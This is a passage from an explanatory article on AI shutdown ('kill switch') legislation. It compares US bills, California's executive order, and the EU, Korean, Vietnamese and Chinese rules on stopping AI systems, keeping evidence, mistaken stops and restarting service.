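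Another House proposal, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". None of these bills is likely to pass soon. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the chance to act before the midterms as essentially gone. The White House accord that six AI companies signed on 29 September recommends internal controls and outside audits. Perez notes that it has no provision for halting a system.

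California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that asks officials to study a mandatory kill switch for the most advanced models. They have until 16 November to report on whether one is feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). They will also consider putting independent auditors inside AI companies and requiring reports when a company loses control of a system. Newsom says the state must act because the federal government has failed to provide meaningful oversight.

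Newsom's AI executive order doesn't require anyone to build a kill switch, although the headline of *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "advancing creation" of one. Two years earlier, Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have required one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The bill would have made developers of certain powerful models maintain the ability to do a full shutdown and state in advance when they would do one.

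California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. However, the law doesn't specify what officials should do with a report, or give them the power to interrupt the model.

The UK had no binding AI statute in July 2026, according to Perez, and its government has rejected a kill-switch amendment.

### Evidence, mistaken stops and restarting

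The table compares four laws with the US House bill. China's 2026 measures cover human-like services, such as companion chatbots.

| Text | Duty to be able to stop | Public power to order a stop | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Withdrawal or recall, but no use of the stop button | Deployers keep logs, with no special rule for a stop |
| Korea's informatization law | Recommended only | Any central agency, to prevent imminent harm to life or body | No rule |
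| Vietnam's AI law | Implied by the duty to repair, suspend or recall | The responsible agency, after a serious incident | Deployers and users record the incident |
| China's 2026 measures | Implied by the duty to limit or stop a service under a major security threat | Regulators, if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious | The provider stores the relevant records |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Large developers | Homeland Security, after a covered incident | The model's weights and operational records |

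The House bill has the clearest rule on evidence. Keeping a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, lets investigators run the same model again. To rerun an agent, they would also need the prompt, the tool results and the harness's settings, much of which may belong to the supplier's customers. Investigators couldn't tell from the supplier's records alone why the refund shop's agent misread an empty delivery date.

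Lawmakers have paid less attention to the harm an unnecessary stop can cause. Perez reproduces the halting provisions of all seven binding instruments, and none specifies who compensates a business for such a stop. Korea's "good cause" exception lets a company resist a request, but doesn't establish who pays if the company complies with a mistaken request. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and the House bill requires Homeland Security to weigh the same risk when it writes its rules.

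The House bill would also let a company contest an order by asking Homeland Security within 48 hours to reconsider. The department would have five days to decide, and the company could then go to a federal appeals court. In the meantime, the company would have to obey the order or face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A mistaken order could last a week before the department corrected it. If the order shut down the model behind the refund agent and the shop had no fallback, a week's outage at $60 a minute would cost the shop $604,800.

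None of the instruments Perez surveys specifies who may authorise a return to service or what evidence they need, and the House bill sets no conditions for resuming service. Perez proposes that emergency orders state these conditions and name who can certify that the company has met them. Orders would also expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that they were necessary.

Under that proposal, a model could return because the authority hadn't renewed its order, even if nobody had shown that the model was safe. Inside a company, the person who wants to restart an agent should have to produce evidence that it is safe. There is a better case for placing some of that burden on a government, which might otherwise use an old suspicion to keep a lawful product off the market indefinitely. The company wouldn't have to restart the model when the order expired, and it should still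 run its own tests before doing so.
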